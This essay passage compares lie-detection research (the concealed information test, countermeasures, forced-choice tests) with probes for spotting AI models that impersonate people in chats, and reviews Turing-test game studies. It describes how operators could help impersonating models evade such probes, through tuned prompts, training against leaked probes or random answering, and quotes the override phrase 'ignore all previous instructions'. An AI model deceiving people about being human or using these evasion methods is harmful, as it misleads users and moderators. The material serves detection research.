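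Older studies of skin conductance allow a similar comparison, because some experimenters made people answer "no" to the critical item and others let them stay silent. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad found an average *d* of 1.59 with the denial and 1.39 with silence. The average was still 1.21 for people who stayed silent and had no particular incentive to hide anything. Most of the effect therefore remains when nobody lies, which favours orienting as the explanation, although a silent person may still be trying to keep calm.

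Orienting doesn't explain everything, though. People blink when a sudden noise startles them, and orienting theory predicts that a recognised item on the screen alters the blink more than an unfamiliar one. Ben-Shakhar describes an experiment that failed to find this difference, and the researchers who ran it proposed inhibition, or holding back a response, as the explanation instead. Brain scans also suggest inhibition, since most studies find more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in self-control, when people conceal what they know. Suchotzki and colleagues connect their prison results with inhibition because offenders may be worse at it than other people. Both processes probably contribute, to different degrees in different measures.

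A questioner in a chat would benefit more from signs of inhibition than of recognition, because they cannot observe what a model recognizes internally but might notice a clumsy evasion when it tries to hide something. We cannot learn from trials on people whether models give themselves away like this.

### Police work in Israel and Japan

When Ben-Shakhar reviewed the field in 2012, he knew of only two published studies of the CIT in real criminal cases. Eitan Elaad led both, using Israeli police investigations. In the first, which measured only skin conductance, the test wrongly flagged 2% of innocent suspects and missed 42% of guilty ones. In the second, which also measured breathing, it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent suspects and missed 20% of guilty ones. The false alarm rates were as low as in the laboratory, but the miss rates were much higher than in the better mock-crime studies.

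Ben-Shakhar and Elaad describe an experiment in which police trainees took a card test under three sets of instructions. Under one set, the trainees believed that the result would help decide whether they were fit for the Israeli police. The examiners identified the chosen cards about equally well under all three, so stress does not obviously explain the test's results.

A more likely cause is that the Israeli examiners asked suspects only about two questions each. Suppose, as in the previous section, that a guilty person reacts most strongly to the critical item 70% of the time. If an examiner asks two questions and requires a match on both, the false alarm rate is 4%, but 51% of guilty people go undetected. With six questions and a cutoff of four, the false alarm rate is 1.7% and only 26% go undetected. This is a crude model of what the police did, but it shows that asking too few questions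 could produce this many misses even if the underlying reaction is intact. The examiners also ran the CIT straight after an ordinary lie detector test, and the repetition may have dulled the suspects' responses.

Another weakness of field studies is that researchers seldom know for certain who was guilty. They often rely on confessions, but a suspect who fails the test may come under more pressure to confess than one who passes. If so, some guilty suspects who pass would never confess, and the data would leave out those misses. A forum moderator who bans accounts for failing an AI probe would face a similar problem, because few banned users would come back to confirm whether they were human.

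The Japanese police run about 5,000 CITs a year. According to Ben-Shakhar, a typical examination has five questions, each repeated five times, and records four bodily measures. The examiners appear to work separately from the rest of the investigation and do not use the test to extract confessions, and Japanese criminal courts have admitted the results as evidence. The test is much less common in the United States. One estimate, which assumed that a CIT needs at least four questions, found that it could have been used in only about 13% of the FBI cases that involved a polygraph. Ben-Shakhar doubts that American crimes offer so many fewer usable details. He attributes the difference more to habit, noting that only five of the twenty certified polygraph schools in the United States formally taught the method. But he found no published study of how accurate the Japanese tests are, so their routine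 use shows only that police can write enough questions.

Japanese examiners sometimes use a version called the searching CIT when they do not know the critical item. They might list places where a murder weapon could be and look for the one that draws the strongest reaction. With a group of suspects, an analyst can look for items that several of them react to. When researchers reanalysed three older data sets as if they didn't know the critical items, this approach identified all of them in most cases. It then separated knowledgeable from ignorant people almost as well as an ordinary CIT, if the group included at least two people with the knowledge and preferably five or more.

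This could help detect impersonators, because a questioner often won't know which requests a particular model avoids. A moderator who suspected fifty accounts could give them all the same sets of harmless requests and look for a cluster that had trouble with the same ones. The moderator would also need to try the sets on ordinary users, since people from the same country or fan club might form clusters too.

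### Details that the guilty forget

A CIT can detect only what the culprit noticed and still remembers. In most laboratory studies, the experimenters made sure that participants learned every critical detail and tested them straight away. When Elaad waited between two days and a week after a mock crime to test participants, several had forgotten one or two of the four critical details. In the six-question example above, a culprit who has forgotten two details and reacts to those questions at random has a 40% chance of being caught, down from 74%.

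People mostly forget peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, and remember central ones, such as the weapon. *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test are less affected by depth of processing* (Gamer and Berti, 2012) tested 20 people a week after a mock crime. Skin conductance was greater for central details than for peripheral ones, but the P300, a brain measure, depended less on the type of detail. The P300 might therefore pick up details that the culprit barely took in.

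*Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2014) tested memories that people had picked up incidentally in daily life. The P300 perfectly separated 12 people who saw items related to their own activities from 12 who saw only irrelevant items. However, with only 12 people to detect, the true miss rate could still be about 20%.

An AI agent can also fail to notice the critical item. Some agents' software may strip hidden text from a web page before the model sees it. A planted instruction would then have no effect, even if the model would have followed it, so passing the test would not be evidence that the subject is human.

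### Details that reach the innocent

When innocent people learn the critical details, they react to them too. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad report that studies of informed innocent participants found false alarm rates between 25% and 50%. In two later experiments that Ben-Shakhar describes, the test could not distinguish informed innocents from the guilty when it was given immediately after the mock crime. After a delay, the informed innocents reacted less strongly because they had forgotten more of the details than the people who had acted them out.

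Researchers have tried to reduce false alarms among informed innocent people by changing the questions. The examiner asks "Did you kill him with a knife?" rather than whether the killer used a knife, so that an innocent person who knows about the knife can truthfully answer no. In one study this reduced false alarms, but only to 50%, and a later study found no benefit. A simpler precaution is to show suspects the questions beforehand and let them point out anything they have already heard about. In one experiment, this preview did not make the test less valid. The precaution works only if the suspect can credibly explain how they learned the detail, for example from an earlier interrogation that mentioned the knife.

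Probes for AIs are especially likely to leak because people share the good ones online. Once a refusal probe becomes well known, a person who receives it may recognise it and jokingly reply, "As a large language model, I'm afraid I can't help with that," which would cause a false alarm. The laboratory studies don't show how common such jokes would be, because few burglary suspects would try to look guilty as a joke. Other people will deliberately use swear words to prove that they are human, which is harmless in itself but gives an impersonator something to copy.

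Publicity also helps impersonators evade an AI probe, a problem with no real equivalent in a police case. A burglar already knows what he stole, so a newspaper report mainly endangers innocent suspects. An impersonator's operator may not know which request will expose it until somebody publishes the probe, but can then write a suitable answer into the system prompt or train the model to give one. A leaked probe can therefore miss more machines while also flagging more people.

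Drawing fresh items for each test gives some protection. The ICML organisers could describe their method publicly because each paper had its own hidden phrases. The Christmas song test lacks this protection, because anyone who has heard how it works can look for the newest song on the list and leave it out as a joke.

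## Experiments with examinees who try to beat the test

Lykken coached his 20 participants and offered them money to beat the test, but he still identified all of them. Later researchers taught people better countermeasures, meaning anything an examinee does on purpose to spoil a test. An impersonator's operator wants it to pass, so experiments with countermeasures are a better guide to its behaviour than trials on cooperative volunteers.

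### Reacting more or reacting less

A burglar can narrow the gap between his reactions to the critical item and to the control items by staying calm when he hears "diamond ring", or by producing a reaction to "gold watch" and "pearl necklace". *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, discusses both strategies. Most of the physical tricks it lists strengthen reactions to the control items. Some examinees bite their tongues, step on a tack hidden in a shoe or press their toes to the floor, while others recall an exciting memory.

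This strategy is easy because pain makes almost anyone sweat. The burglar only has to know which items are the controls, and he always does, because the same memory that makes the ring stand out lets him rule out the other four answers. An innocent suspect doesn't know which items are the controls, so if he bites his tongue at random, he may do it when the ring comes up. The National Research Council cites evidence from polygraph tests that some countermeasures make innocent people look more deceptive.

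Reacting less to the ring is harder, because the burglar would have to suppress an involuntary response. The Council describes a widespread belief that neither physical nor mental tricks can do this, but it found no published research on the question. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019) describes an early study in which aiming a trick at the critical item made people easier to detect from their skin responses.

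An AI in a chat could use the same two strategies. Given the five Christmas songs, an impersonator that avoids quoting "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer" could also garble "Jingle Bells" and skip a line of "Silent Night", so that no one song stands out. Or it could type out "Rudolph", which an instruction or further training might get it to do.

### Skin conductance and breathing

*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (Honts and colleagues, 1996) describes a mock-crime experiment with 40 people that used standard field equipment and offered everyone money for appearing truthful on the test. The experimenters told some of the participants who knew details of the crime how the test works, and trained them either to press their toes to the floor or to count backwards by sevens. Both reduced the test's accuracy, and toe pressing reduced it more.

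How much countermeasures weaken detection depends on what the examiner records. According to Ben-Shakhar, the mental trick weakened detection from skin conductance in this experiment and in one of his own, but detection from breathing held up in both. Elaad and Zvi describe a more recent study in which skin responses were again more vulnerable than heart rate or breathing, and eye measures such as blinking were more vulnerable still. However, one experiment found that only physical tricks, not mental ones, weakened detection from skin responses. In all the studies Elaad and Zvi review, guilty people who used countermeasures still reacted more strongly to the critical items than uninformed innocent people did.

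Japanese examiners rely on this difference between measures. According to *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, they record breathing along with other responses, which makes it harder for a mental trick to change the result. They also watch for frequent movements, sighs and sniffing, and tell the examinee to stop. A questioner in a chat can't measure breathing, but could similarly score several features of a reply, such as its length, whether the examinee complies and any excuse given.

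Experimenters usually tell participants exactly which control items to react to, so their results show what a trained person can do rather than what a suspect would think of doing. Elaad and Zvi instead had 120 students play a murderer and let them answer "yes" to as many control items as they liked, falsely confirming details such as the wrong colour of shirt. The students were told that frequent lying would confuse the polygraph, and they stood to lose course credit if they failed. Those who scored higher on narcissism or thought themselves good liars used the trick more often. The experiment gave conflicting results on how using the trick related to reactions to the critical items, so people who readily use countermeasures may not be very skilled at them.

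All of this research used mock crimes, and most of the examiners were researchers or their assistants. The National Research Council thought countermeasures might work better or worse in real cases. But the training was very short in the experiments where countermeasures worked, so a motivated person with more time could plausibly do better.

### Fooling a brain-wave test

Lykken expected brain measures to be safe from such tricks, noting in 1998 that nobody had shown people could change the P300 at will. When researchers tried distracting examinees by having them count backwards by sevens, it had little effect. But Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues found countermeasures that worked, which they reported in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (2004).

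Items that are both rare and meaningful evoke a P300. In the test, a sixth of the words were details of a mock crime, such as stealing a ring from a laboratory drawer. Another sixth were targets, harmless words that participants had to acknowledge by pressing "yes" to show that they were paying attention. The other two thirds were controls. These are normally meaningless to a guilty person, so the crime details stand out.

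As a countermeasure, participants gave the control words a meaning. When they saw a control word from one category, such as a piece of jewellery other than the ring, they pressed the left forefinger imperceptibly against the leg. For another category they wiggled a big toe inside the shoe, and for another they imagined the experimenter slapping them. One category needed no act because it also stood out, as the only one without an act.

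Each group had 11 students. The test caught nine of the guilty students who used no countermeasure (82%) and two of those who did (18%), and it wrongly flagged one innocent student. The exact rates are uncertain with so few people, but a drop this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The covert acts slowed people down on average, which might help an examiner spot them, but at least five countermeasure users were as quick as ordinary guilty participants. All five beat the test, and the two slowest users failed it.

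In a second experiment, advanced students hid their date of birth in three weekly sessions. The test caught 12 of 13 in the first week, when they knew of no countermeasure, and 6 of 12 in the second, when they used one. This time the countermeasure was conspicuous, because most of the students took more than twice as long to respond to the control dates. But in a follow-up, the students found it easy to slow down on every item, which hid the difference.

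In the third week, Rosenfeld and colleagues told the participants to stop using the trick. Their response times returned to normal, but the test caught only 7 of 12, and the brain responses of the other five looked like those of innocent people. Repeated testing alone does not seem to explain this, because the test still caught 9 of 10 people in a control group that had never learned the trick. The groups are too small to rule out chance. If the effect is real, though, one practice session can change how someone reacts a week later, when they are no longer doing anything deliberate that an examiner could notice.

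Brain imaging has a similar weakness. Ganis and colleagues (2011), in *Lying in the Scanner*, trained people to use covert countermeasures during a CIT in a brain scanner. Accuracy in individual participants fell from 100% to 33%.

### Tests designed to resist

Rosenfeld's group responded with the complex trial protocol. In the older P300 test, the examinee has to decide whether each word is a target while also recognising or failing to recognise it, and the two tasks compete for attention. The new protocol separates them. The examinee first presses a button that means only "I saw it", then makes the target judgement about something else. This leaves a larger P300 to the critical item, which is harder to cover up, according to *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). Extra mental work is also easier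 to notice, because it delays the button press, which should be nearly automatic.

Examinees can learn to remove that delay. *Evidence of memory from brain data*, a legal review, describes training in "lumping", performing the covert act and pressing the button as a single action. Response times then no longer reveal the countermeasure. The P300 still identified more than 80% of guilty people who had this training, compared with over 90% in earlier reports.

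Much of this evidence comes from the laboratory that invented the protocol. Lukács and colleagues published the first independent study in 2016. Zheng and colleagues cite it as one demonstration that the protocol resists countermeasures, although its title mentions "vulnerabilities" as well as corroboration.

Zheng and colleagues instead measured how people react to being told whether they have been caught. Thirty students stole a ring from a drawer, thirty did the same and learned a countermeasure, and thirty stole nothing. Each then denied recognising the ring and four other pieces of jewellery. After every answer, the screen showed a star while a lie detector supposedly analysed the person's brain waves, then gave a verdict of "+4" for telling the truth or "−2" for lying. The verdicts were random for the ring and the control items. The countermeasure was to think of one's own first name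 at one control item and one's surname at another.

Countermeasures reduced the AUC of the usual recognition signal from 0.82 to 0.69. But the P300 that followed the verdict separated guilty from innocent people with an AUC of 0.80 without countermeasures and 0.86 with them. The rise is well within the margin of error, and the statistical evidence that countermeasures have no effect on this signal is also weak. Zheng and colleagues suggest that guilty people care most about the verdict on the item they are hiding, whatever they do about the other items.

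The result is encouraging, but the trick targeted only reactions to the jewellery. Nobody taught the students to manage their reactions to the verdicts, for instance by thinking of their names when a verdict appeared after a control item. Under countermeasures, combining all the brain signals did worse than using the verdict signal alone (0.79 against 0.86), because the combination included the weakened signals. An examiner who didn't know which countermeasure to expect could not have chosen the best signal in advance.

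A questioner could try something similar in a chat by saying, after randomly chosen answers, that they sounded like a machine's. An impersonator defending itself more elaborately after the critical questions than after the controls would be a sign of concealment. People may also resent the accusation, so only the difference between the two kinds of question would be evidence.

### Giving people a graph of their own eyes

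People find it difficult to control their eye movements while also trying to do something else. Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues (2023), in *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces*, showed students in Paris four faces for five seconds and asked them to memorise all four. In half of the trials, one was a celebrity such as Angela Merkel or Emmanuel Macron. A single face then appeared, and the student had to indicate whether it was one of the four.

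The students tended to look at the celebrity during the first second and then avoid that face, probably because they needed the time to memorise the strangers. They were split into three groups of 15. The first only did the memory task, the second also had to hide which faces they knew, and the third had to do both and was also advised to look equally at all four faces. All three groups showed the same pattern, so being told roughly how to beat the test did not help.

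Another 30 students got better preparation from a three-minute slideshow that showed them the gaze pattern they needed to avoid. Halfway through the test, half of them saw the general pattern again, while the others saw a graph of their own gaze during the first 32 trials. In the remaining 32 trials, the pattern disappeared in the group that had seen their own results, but not in the other group.

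Even then, a classifier that combined several measures, including how many times the students' eyes stopped on each face, distinguished trials with a celebrity from trials without one almost perfectly. The graph had shown the students only how they divided their viewing time, so they may have corrected that but not the other measures.

The classifier's accuracy may be misleading, though. When Delmas and colleagues randomly labelled faces as famous or unknown, one version of the classifier still reached an average AUC of 0.82 in the group with individual feedback, instead of the expected 0.5. It may therefore have picked up something other than familiarity. The experiment also had no examinees who recognised none of the faces, and used trials without a celebrity in their place.

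### Pretending not to know

The symptom validity test from the first section is the test most like a chat. It is a forced-choice test, and it scores only deliberate answers.

Psychologists use forced-choice tests on people who may be faking memory loss, poor eyesight or a disability. The examinee sees two answers and has to pick the right one, guessing if necessary. "I don't know" is not allowed, which helps the examiner because someone who says it to every question never contradicts themselves. *Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* explains the principle behind the coin test described earlier: the examiner wants to learn whether the examinee knows the answer, and a lie reveals that as well as the truth does.

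On questions with two possible answers, someone who doesn't know the answers will be right about half the time. A person pretending not to know often overlooks this. He avoids the right answers because choosing one feels like a confession, so over many questions he scores below chance.

Take a test with 50 questions and two answers to each. The chance that an ignorant person gets 17 or fewer right is

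P(X ≤ 17) = Σ C(50, k) / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.016, summing over k from 0 to 17

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k questions right. An examiner who flags anyone scoring 17 or less therefore accuses about 1.6% of ignorant people, close to the rate for the six-question CIT. If a pretender lets himself choose the right answer 30% of the time, the test catches him with a probability of 78%. At 40%, the probability drops to 24%. At 50% he is as safe as an innocent person.

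The number of options also matters, and a tester looking for clumsy concealment should offer two words per round instead of five. The Finnish vocabulary test described earlier had thirty rounds with five options, so a guesser would average only six right answers, which leaves little room to score lower. Flagging anyone with at most one right answer gives about 1% false alarms, but it catches only 18% of pretenders who choose the right word half as often as a guesser would. With two options, flagging anyone with eight or fewer right answers catches 67% of them, with a slightly lower false alarm rate.

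In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024) extended the method to general knowledge. They asked 277 students to deny being enrolled at their own college, as a stand-in for suspects who deny belonging to a terrorist organisation. The test worked about as well as it does for memories of a particular event. This is relevant to AI because an impersonator that claims to know no Finnish is hiding general knowledge rather than a memory of something it did.

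The obvious way to try to beat a forced choice test is to answer at random. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, write that a substantial proportion of pretenders do this on purpose and that the test misses them. They examined whether other features of the answers could expose this strategy in 73 people who feigned red-green colour blindness. These features included a bias within the test that a normal total score might hide, and the number of runs, which are unbroken stretches of right or wrong answers.

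Runs are informative because people who try to look random tend to switch too often between right and wrong answers. Suppose someone gets exactly 25 of 50 questions right, the score expected from guessing. A real guesser with that score would have 26 runs on average, and would have 34 or more only about 1.6% of the time. A pretender who alternates too often could have more than that and be detected. But if he secretly tosses a coin for each answer, his answers have the same distribution as a guesser's, and neither the score nor the runs can distinguish them.

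Whether a language model can beat the test depends largely on the wording of its instructions. Dingeto told his models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. A model that did this on twenty questions with four options each would get none right, while an examinee who didn't know the answers and guessed would do so only about 0.3% of the time. An operator who understands the test would instead tell the model to choose answers at random, or give it a random number generator. Without a generator, the model would have to imitate chance itself, and its answers might show patterns, as people's do.

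A tester could make random answering easier to detect by revealing the right answer after each round and repeating the same words later. A person who knows no Finnish would start to remember that *koira* means "dog", while an agent that kept choosing at random would not improve. To pass, the agent would have to imitate how fast a person learns. Some people won't bother to learn, so the tester would need to try this on real users before treating a score that doesn't improve as suspicious.

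### When countermeasures succeed

Every successful countermeasure to the CIT described above depended on knowing which items were critical. Human culprits know this by definition, but an AI's operator may not. If he has never noticed that his agent avoids modern song lyrics, he can't tell it to garble old carols too. He could instead tell it to refuse a third of all odd requests. This would make critical and control items harder to tell apart even if he didn't know which were which, though a longer test could average out the added noise.

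Practice helps most when examinees can see their own results. The Paris students changed their gaze after looking at a graph once, although general advice had failed. An operator can give an AI agent far more practice. The operator can run a known probe on the agent thousands of times and keep the changes that lower its score, or train the model directly against the probe.

Examinees also do best against measures they know about. Rosenfeld's students hid the delay caused by their covert acts once they tried to slow down on every item, while Zheng's participants used a trick that covered only the jewellery, so it didn't hide their reactions to the verdicts. In a chat, the operator sees every reply, but the questioner can keep secret which replies count and how she combines them, at least until she has used the test often enough for him to work it out from which of his accounts get banned.

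## Games in which people question a hidden partner

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. More than a million people have questioned a hidden partner in online versions of this Turing test, and some tried refusal probes. The bots were mostly grade one impersonators, which are ordinary models with a persona in the system prompt, and used software that delayed their replies to simulate typing.

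### Refusal probes in "Human or Not?"

The company AI21 Labs ran *Human or Not?* in 2023. In the first month, more than 1.5 million people played over 10 million chats. A chat lasted two minutes, and each message was limited to 20 seconds and 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five. The bots used several models, including GPT-4, and each had a name, a job and a personality. Some made spelling mistakes, and some left the chat if the player was offensive. Players recognised bots 60% of the time and people 73% of the time.

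In 32,000 chats, the player asked for something that AIs typically refuse to do. According to *Human or Not?*, these players recognised 64.9% of bots and 74.8% of people. Since players took 27% of people for bots overall and 25.2% in these chats, the likelihood ratios of a "bot" verdict are:

all chats: 0.60 / 0.27 ≈ 2.2

chats with a refusal probe: 0.649 / 0.252 ≈ 2.6

If half the partners are bots, a "bot" verdict is right 69% of the time overall and 72% after a refusal probe. The CIT figures cited earlier for people gave a ratio of about 21.

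Some other groups of players did about as well by this measure:

| Chats in which the player... | Bots recognised | People recognised | Likelihood ratio of a "bot" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| did anything (all chats) | 60% | 73% | 2.2 |
| asked for something AIs typically refuse | 64.9% | 74.8% | 2.6 |
| used rude or vulgar language | 63.6% | 76.2% | 2.7 |
| was very polite | 52.2% | 80.9% | 2.7 |
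| talked about social media trends | 55.4% | 79.7% | 2.7 |
| wrote like an AI | 54.6% | 80.5% | 2.8 |

The ratio alone can be misleading. Players who talked about social media trends missed more bots than average, and their ratio is high only because they rarely called anyone a bot. Players who used refusal probes or rude language identified both bots and humans more accurately than average. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, each group's AUC is about 0.77, compared with 0.73 for all chats, so rude language went with the same small improvement as refusal probes.

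These figures also don't show that the probe caused it. Players chose their own questions and could play as often as they liked, so those who thought of asking for something forbidden may have been more experienced or attentive. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that, in a similar game, questioners who had played more games were more accurate.

The ratios also describe the players' verdicts, not how often their partners refused. To tell how strongly a refusal suggests a bot, one would need the refusal rates for both bots and people, and *Human or Not?* gives neither. Many people presumably refused too, since few would explain to a stranger how to break into a car. But someone who replies "lol no" has refused and still sounds human. A bot instructed to leave when offended can also make a refusal seem human by acting offended and leaving.

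Moderation may also have weakened the probe. The game ended a chat as soon as its filter flagged a player's message as abusive, so the most offensive requests never got an answer. It also removed flagged text from the bots' replies.

### What a swear word is worth

The probe had a larger effect on whether partners recognised the questioners as human, which they did 85.1% of the time, compared with the usual 73%. Players who used rude or vulgar language were recognised as human slightly more often, at 86.7%. Many players evidently thought that an AI would not use such language.

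But the game's designers could make a bot vulgar, and players recognised vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time, so 47.9% passed as human, compared with 40% of bots in general. Swearing raised the chance of being judged human by more percentage points for people than for bots, but it did not make a "human" verdict more trustworthy. The verdict's likelihood ratio in favour of a human was 0.867/0.479 ≈ 1.8 for vulgar partners and 0.73/0.40 ≈ 1.8 for all partners.

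A made-up example shows how a swear word can lose its value as evidence that a hidden partner is human. Suppose 40% of people will type a mild swear word when a stranger asks, but only 4% of ordinary AI assistants will. A person is then ten times as likely as a bot to comply. If an operator adds a sentence to the system prompt and 40% of the bots comply, the word is no evidence either way. If 80% comply, a bot is twice as likely as a person to type it. The questioner can't tell which case applies because she can't see the prompt.

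Jones and Bergen tested many prompts telling GPT-4 to pose as a human in five-minute chats. Questioners judged the model human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on the prompt. The most successful prompt, which Jones and Bergen published, described a sassy young person who types in lowercase, admits to not knowing much and swears occasionally. They did not test the swearing separately, but changing the number of spelling mistakes in this prompt from "few" to "some" was associated with a rise from 35% to 50% in the share of games in which the model was judged human.

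Rudeness can help even a simple program pass as human. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, follows fixed rules and often rephrases a person's words as a question. In a later experiment, some questioners thought it was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.

### A person and an AI on the same screen

That later experiment is the closest to Turing's original game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave each questioner a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI on the other. The questioner could write to both for up to five minutes and then said which was the human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 valid games.

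Questioners chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when its prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose Llama 3.1, an open model, in 56% of games when it had the same persona. When the prompt gave only background information and the goal of convincing the questioner, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama 3.1. An operator therefore has to put some thought into the prompt. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so.

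Jones and Bergen report that questioners in earlier three-party experiments identified older models as the AI more than 90% of the time. In their own experiments, questioners picked the real person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were not simply inattentive.

The questioners' accuracy in this game is in effect an AUC, because it is the chance that a real person seems more human than the AI. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, it was 0.27. A score so far below 0.5 means that the questioners noticed real differences but interpreted them backwards, so someone who always chose the partner who seemed *less* human would have been right 73% of the time. This strategy wouldn't work for long, because an operator could tone down the persona until it seemed no more human than the average person.

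Most questioners did not try anything like a CIT. In 61% of games they made small talk, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the partner was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Prolific workers were more likely than students to ask their partners to say something taboo, but students were better at finding the human. The students' advantage held for all but one type of question, so it probably came from something other than which questions they chose. They may have recognised each other by campus slang or knowledge of local lunch spots.

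The most accurate questioners tried to override the AI's instructions, with messages such as "ignore all previous instructions", or typed something bizarre, such as random letters. Both tactics were fairly rare. An override, like a refusal probe, relies on a trained habit, in this case obedience. It may also be fairer to innocent people, because they can ignore a strange command without using bad language or breaking a religious rule. But Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the overrides worked or whether skilled questioners happened to use them.

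The most effective questions also change from one experiment to the next. In the 2023 game, questioners did best when they switched to another language, tested the partner's humour or asked about human experiences. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had 500 people each take part in one five-minute chat. Questioners reached a correct verdict in 78% of games with questions about logic or maths and in 75% of games with questions about human experiences. By 2026, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Models and prompts had changed by then, so a questioner shouldn't rely on an old list of good questions.

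Questioners still could not reliably identify the AI when they had more time. Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party game with 205 people from Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Questioners exchanged a median of 22 messages with each partner, yet they chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and Llama 3.1 in 56%. They were no more accurate in games with more messages, or if they knew more about language models. However, these questioners were members of the public, and a specialist with a prepared series of probes might do better in 15 minutes.

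Another large study suggests that the models are catching up. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 AI agents with 636 people on six tasks, including conversation. The 72,191 tests used 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges.

### Reading a chat without taking part

A forum moderator often has to judge a conversation that someone else has already had. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave students 500 transcripts from the 2023 game. The students identified the partner correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the original questioners in the same chats. This suggests that a judge needs to ask the questions, although the two groups may have differed in other ways, since the questioners came from social media and the students from a university.

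Most of the gap disappeared when Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the comparison with questioners and readers from the same student population. *Judging the Judges* (2025) reports that questioners were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Readers recognised people about as well as questioners did (73% against 71%) but were somewhat worse at recognising AIs (53% against 60%).

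The comparison shows that these questioners gained little from choosing the next question themselves, though they might have gained more with better follow-up questions. It doesn't show that asking questions is useless, because the readers also benefited from seeing the answers to questions meant to find out whether the partner was an AI.

AI judges given the transcripts also perform poorly. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 was right only 36.4% of the time. In *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, the journalist Rachit Agarwal (2026) reported on a study in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

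### People taken for machines

Even people who answered sincerely were often mistaken for machines in these games. Players of *Human or Not?* took 27% of people for bots. In the 2024 experiment, questioners took 33% of people for AIs after a five-minute chat. In the three-party game, a questioner who picks the AI as the human also labels the human as a machine. This happened to nearly three quarters of the people who competed against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

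In *Human or Not?*, very polite people were more than twice as likely as rude people to be mistaken for bots. Partners recognised the very polite players as human 69.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the rude ones. In *Judging the Judges*, people's reasons for calling someone an AI included excessive politeness, formal language and perfect grammar, which a careful writer or someone who learned English at school might also show.

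Caution can look just as suspicious. Jones and Bergen show a chat in which a questioner was completely certain that a person was an AI, partly because the person wouldn't tell a stranger where they grew up. In *Judging the Judges*, another questioner was equally certain that a person was an AI, partly because the person planned to bring chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving meal with friends.

A refusal probe would add to these errors. Someone who avoids swearing for religious reasons will refuse to type a swear word even when asked repeatedly, and so will a support worker whose employer reads the chats. Nobody knows how many such people the games misjudged. *Human or Not?* required no registration, so researchers can't tell from its data whether religious people or people writing in a second language faced more accusations.

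Wrong guesses matter more in moderation than in these games, because a player loses nothing but a moderator may ban someone by mistake. If one chat in a hundred were with an AI, as in the earlier example, and a moderator judged as well as the players who used refusal probes, only 2.5% of the chats she flagged would be with an AI.

If she ignored refusals and treated only compliance as evidence, nobody would be banned for being too polite to swear, but a bot that swears on request would also pass.

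Some people also choose to look like machines. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases that people typed in *Human or Not?*, so people do give the kind of joke reply that could spoil a well-known probe. Partners still correctly judged 75.3% of the players who used such phrases to be human. The people most often taken for bots reused replies that real bots had given them in earlier games.

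### Designing a harder game

None of these games required people to use the best questions available. An adversarial Turing test would, because its judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour people and expose the machine. *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, sketches a possible procedure. Judges see written answers from panels of four. Some panels contain three people and an AI, while others contain four people, and the judges know only that a panel may include zero to four AIs. The all-human panels show how often judges accuse people when no AI is present. If judges flag people in those panels as often as they flag the AI in the others, their accusations do not distinguish AIs from people.

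All-human panels would be useful in any trial of a refusal probe, but other parts of the plan suit an impersonator less well. A second AI would tidy everyone's style, which would hide differences in tone between a person's refusal and a machine's. The plan also forbids fine-tuning the AI for the test, although a determined operator would do exactly that. And the AI passes if judges do not flag it significantly more often than they flag people, so a small trial could pass an AI merely by having too little data to detect a difference. Including ELIZA, as Jones and Bergen did, helps to show whether a trial can detect anything. (LessWrong's filter automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with AI, which may or may not have been another false alarm.)

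*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes a symmetric test with several people and several AIs. If this means that everyone both asks and answers, it could share a weakness that Jones and Bergen saw in *Human or Not?*, where players had to spend part of a short chat defending their own humanity. A questioner who doesn't also have to answer questions has more time for probes.

Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for correct answers, letting people practise with feedback and running games for an hour or more. They also want to know whether techniques such as overriding instructions can be taught. Researchers could test what a refusal probe contributes by randomly assigning questioners to use one or ask an ordinary question, then recording each refusal and the final verdict.

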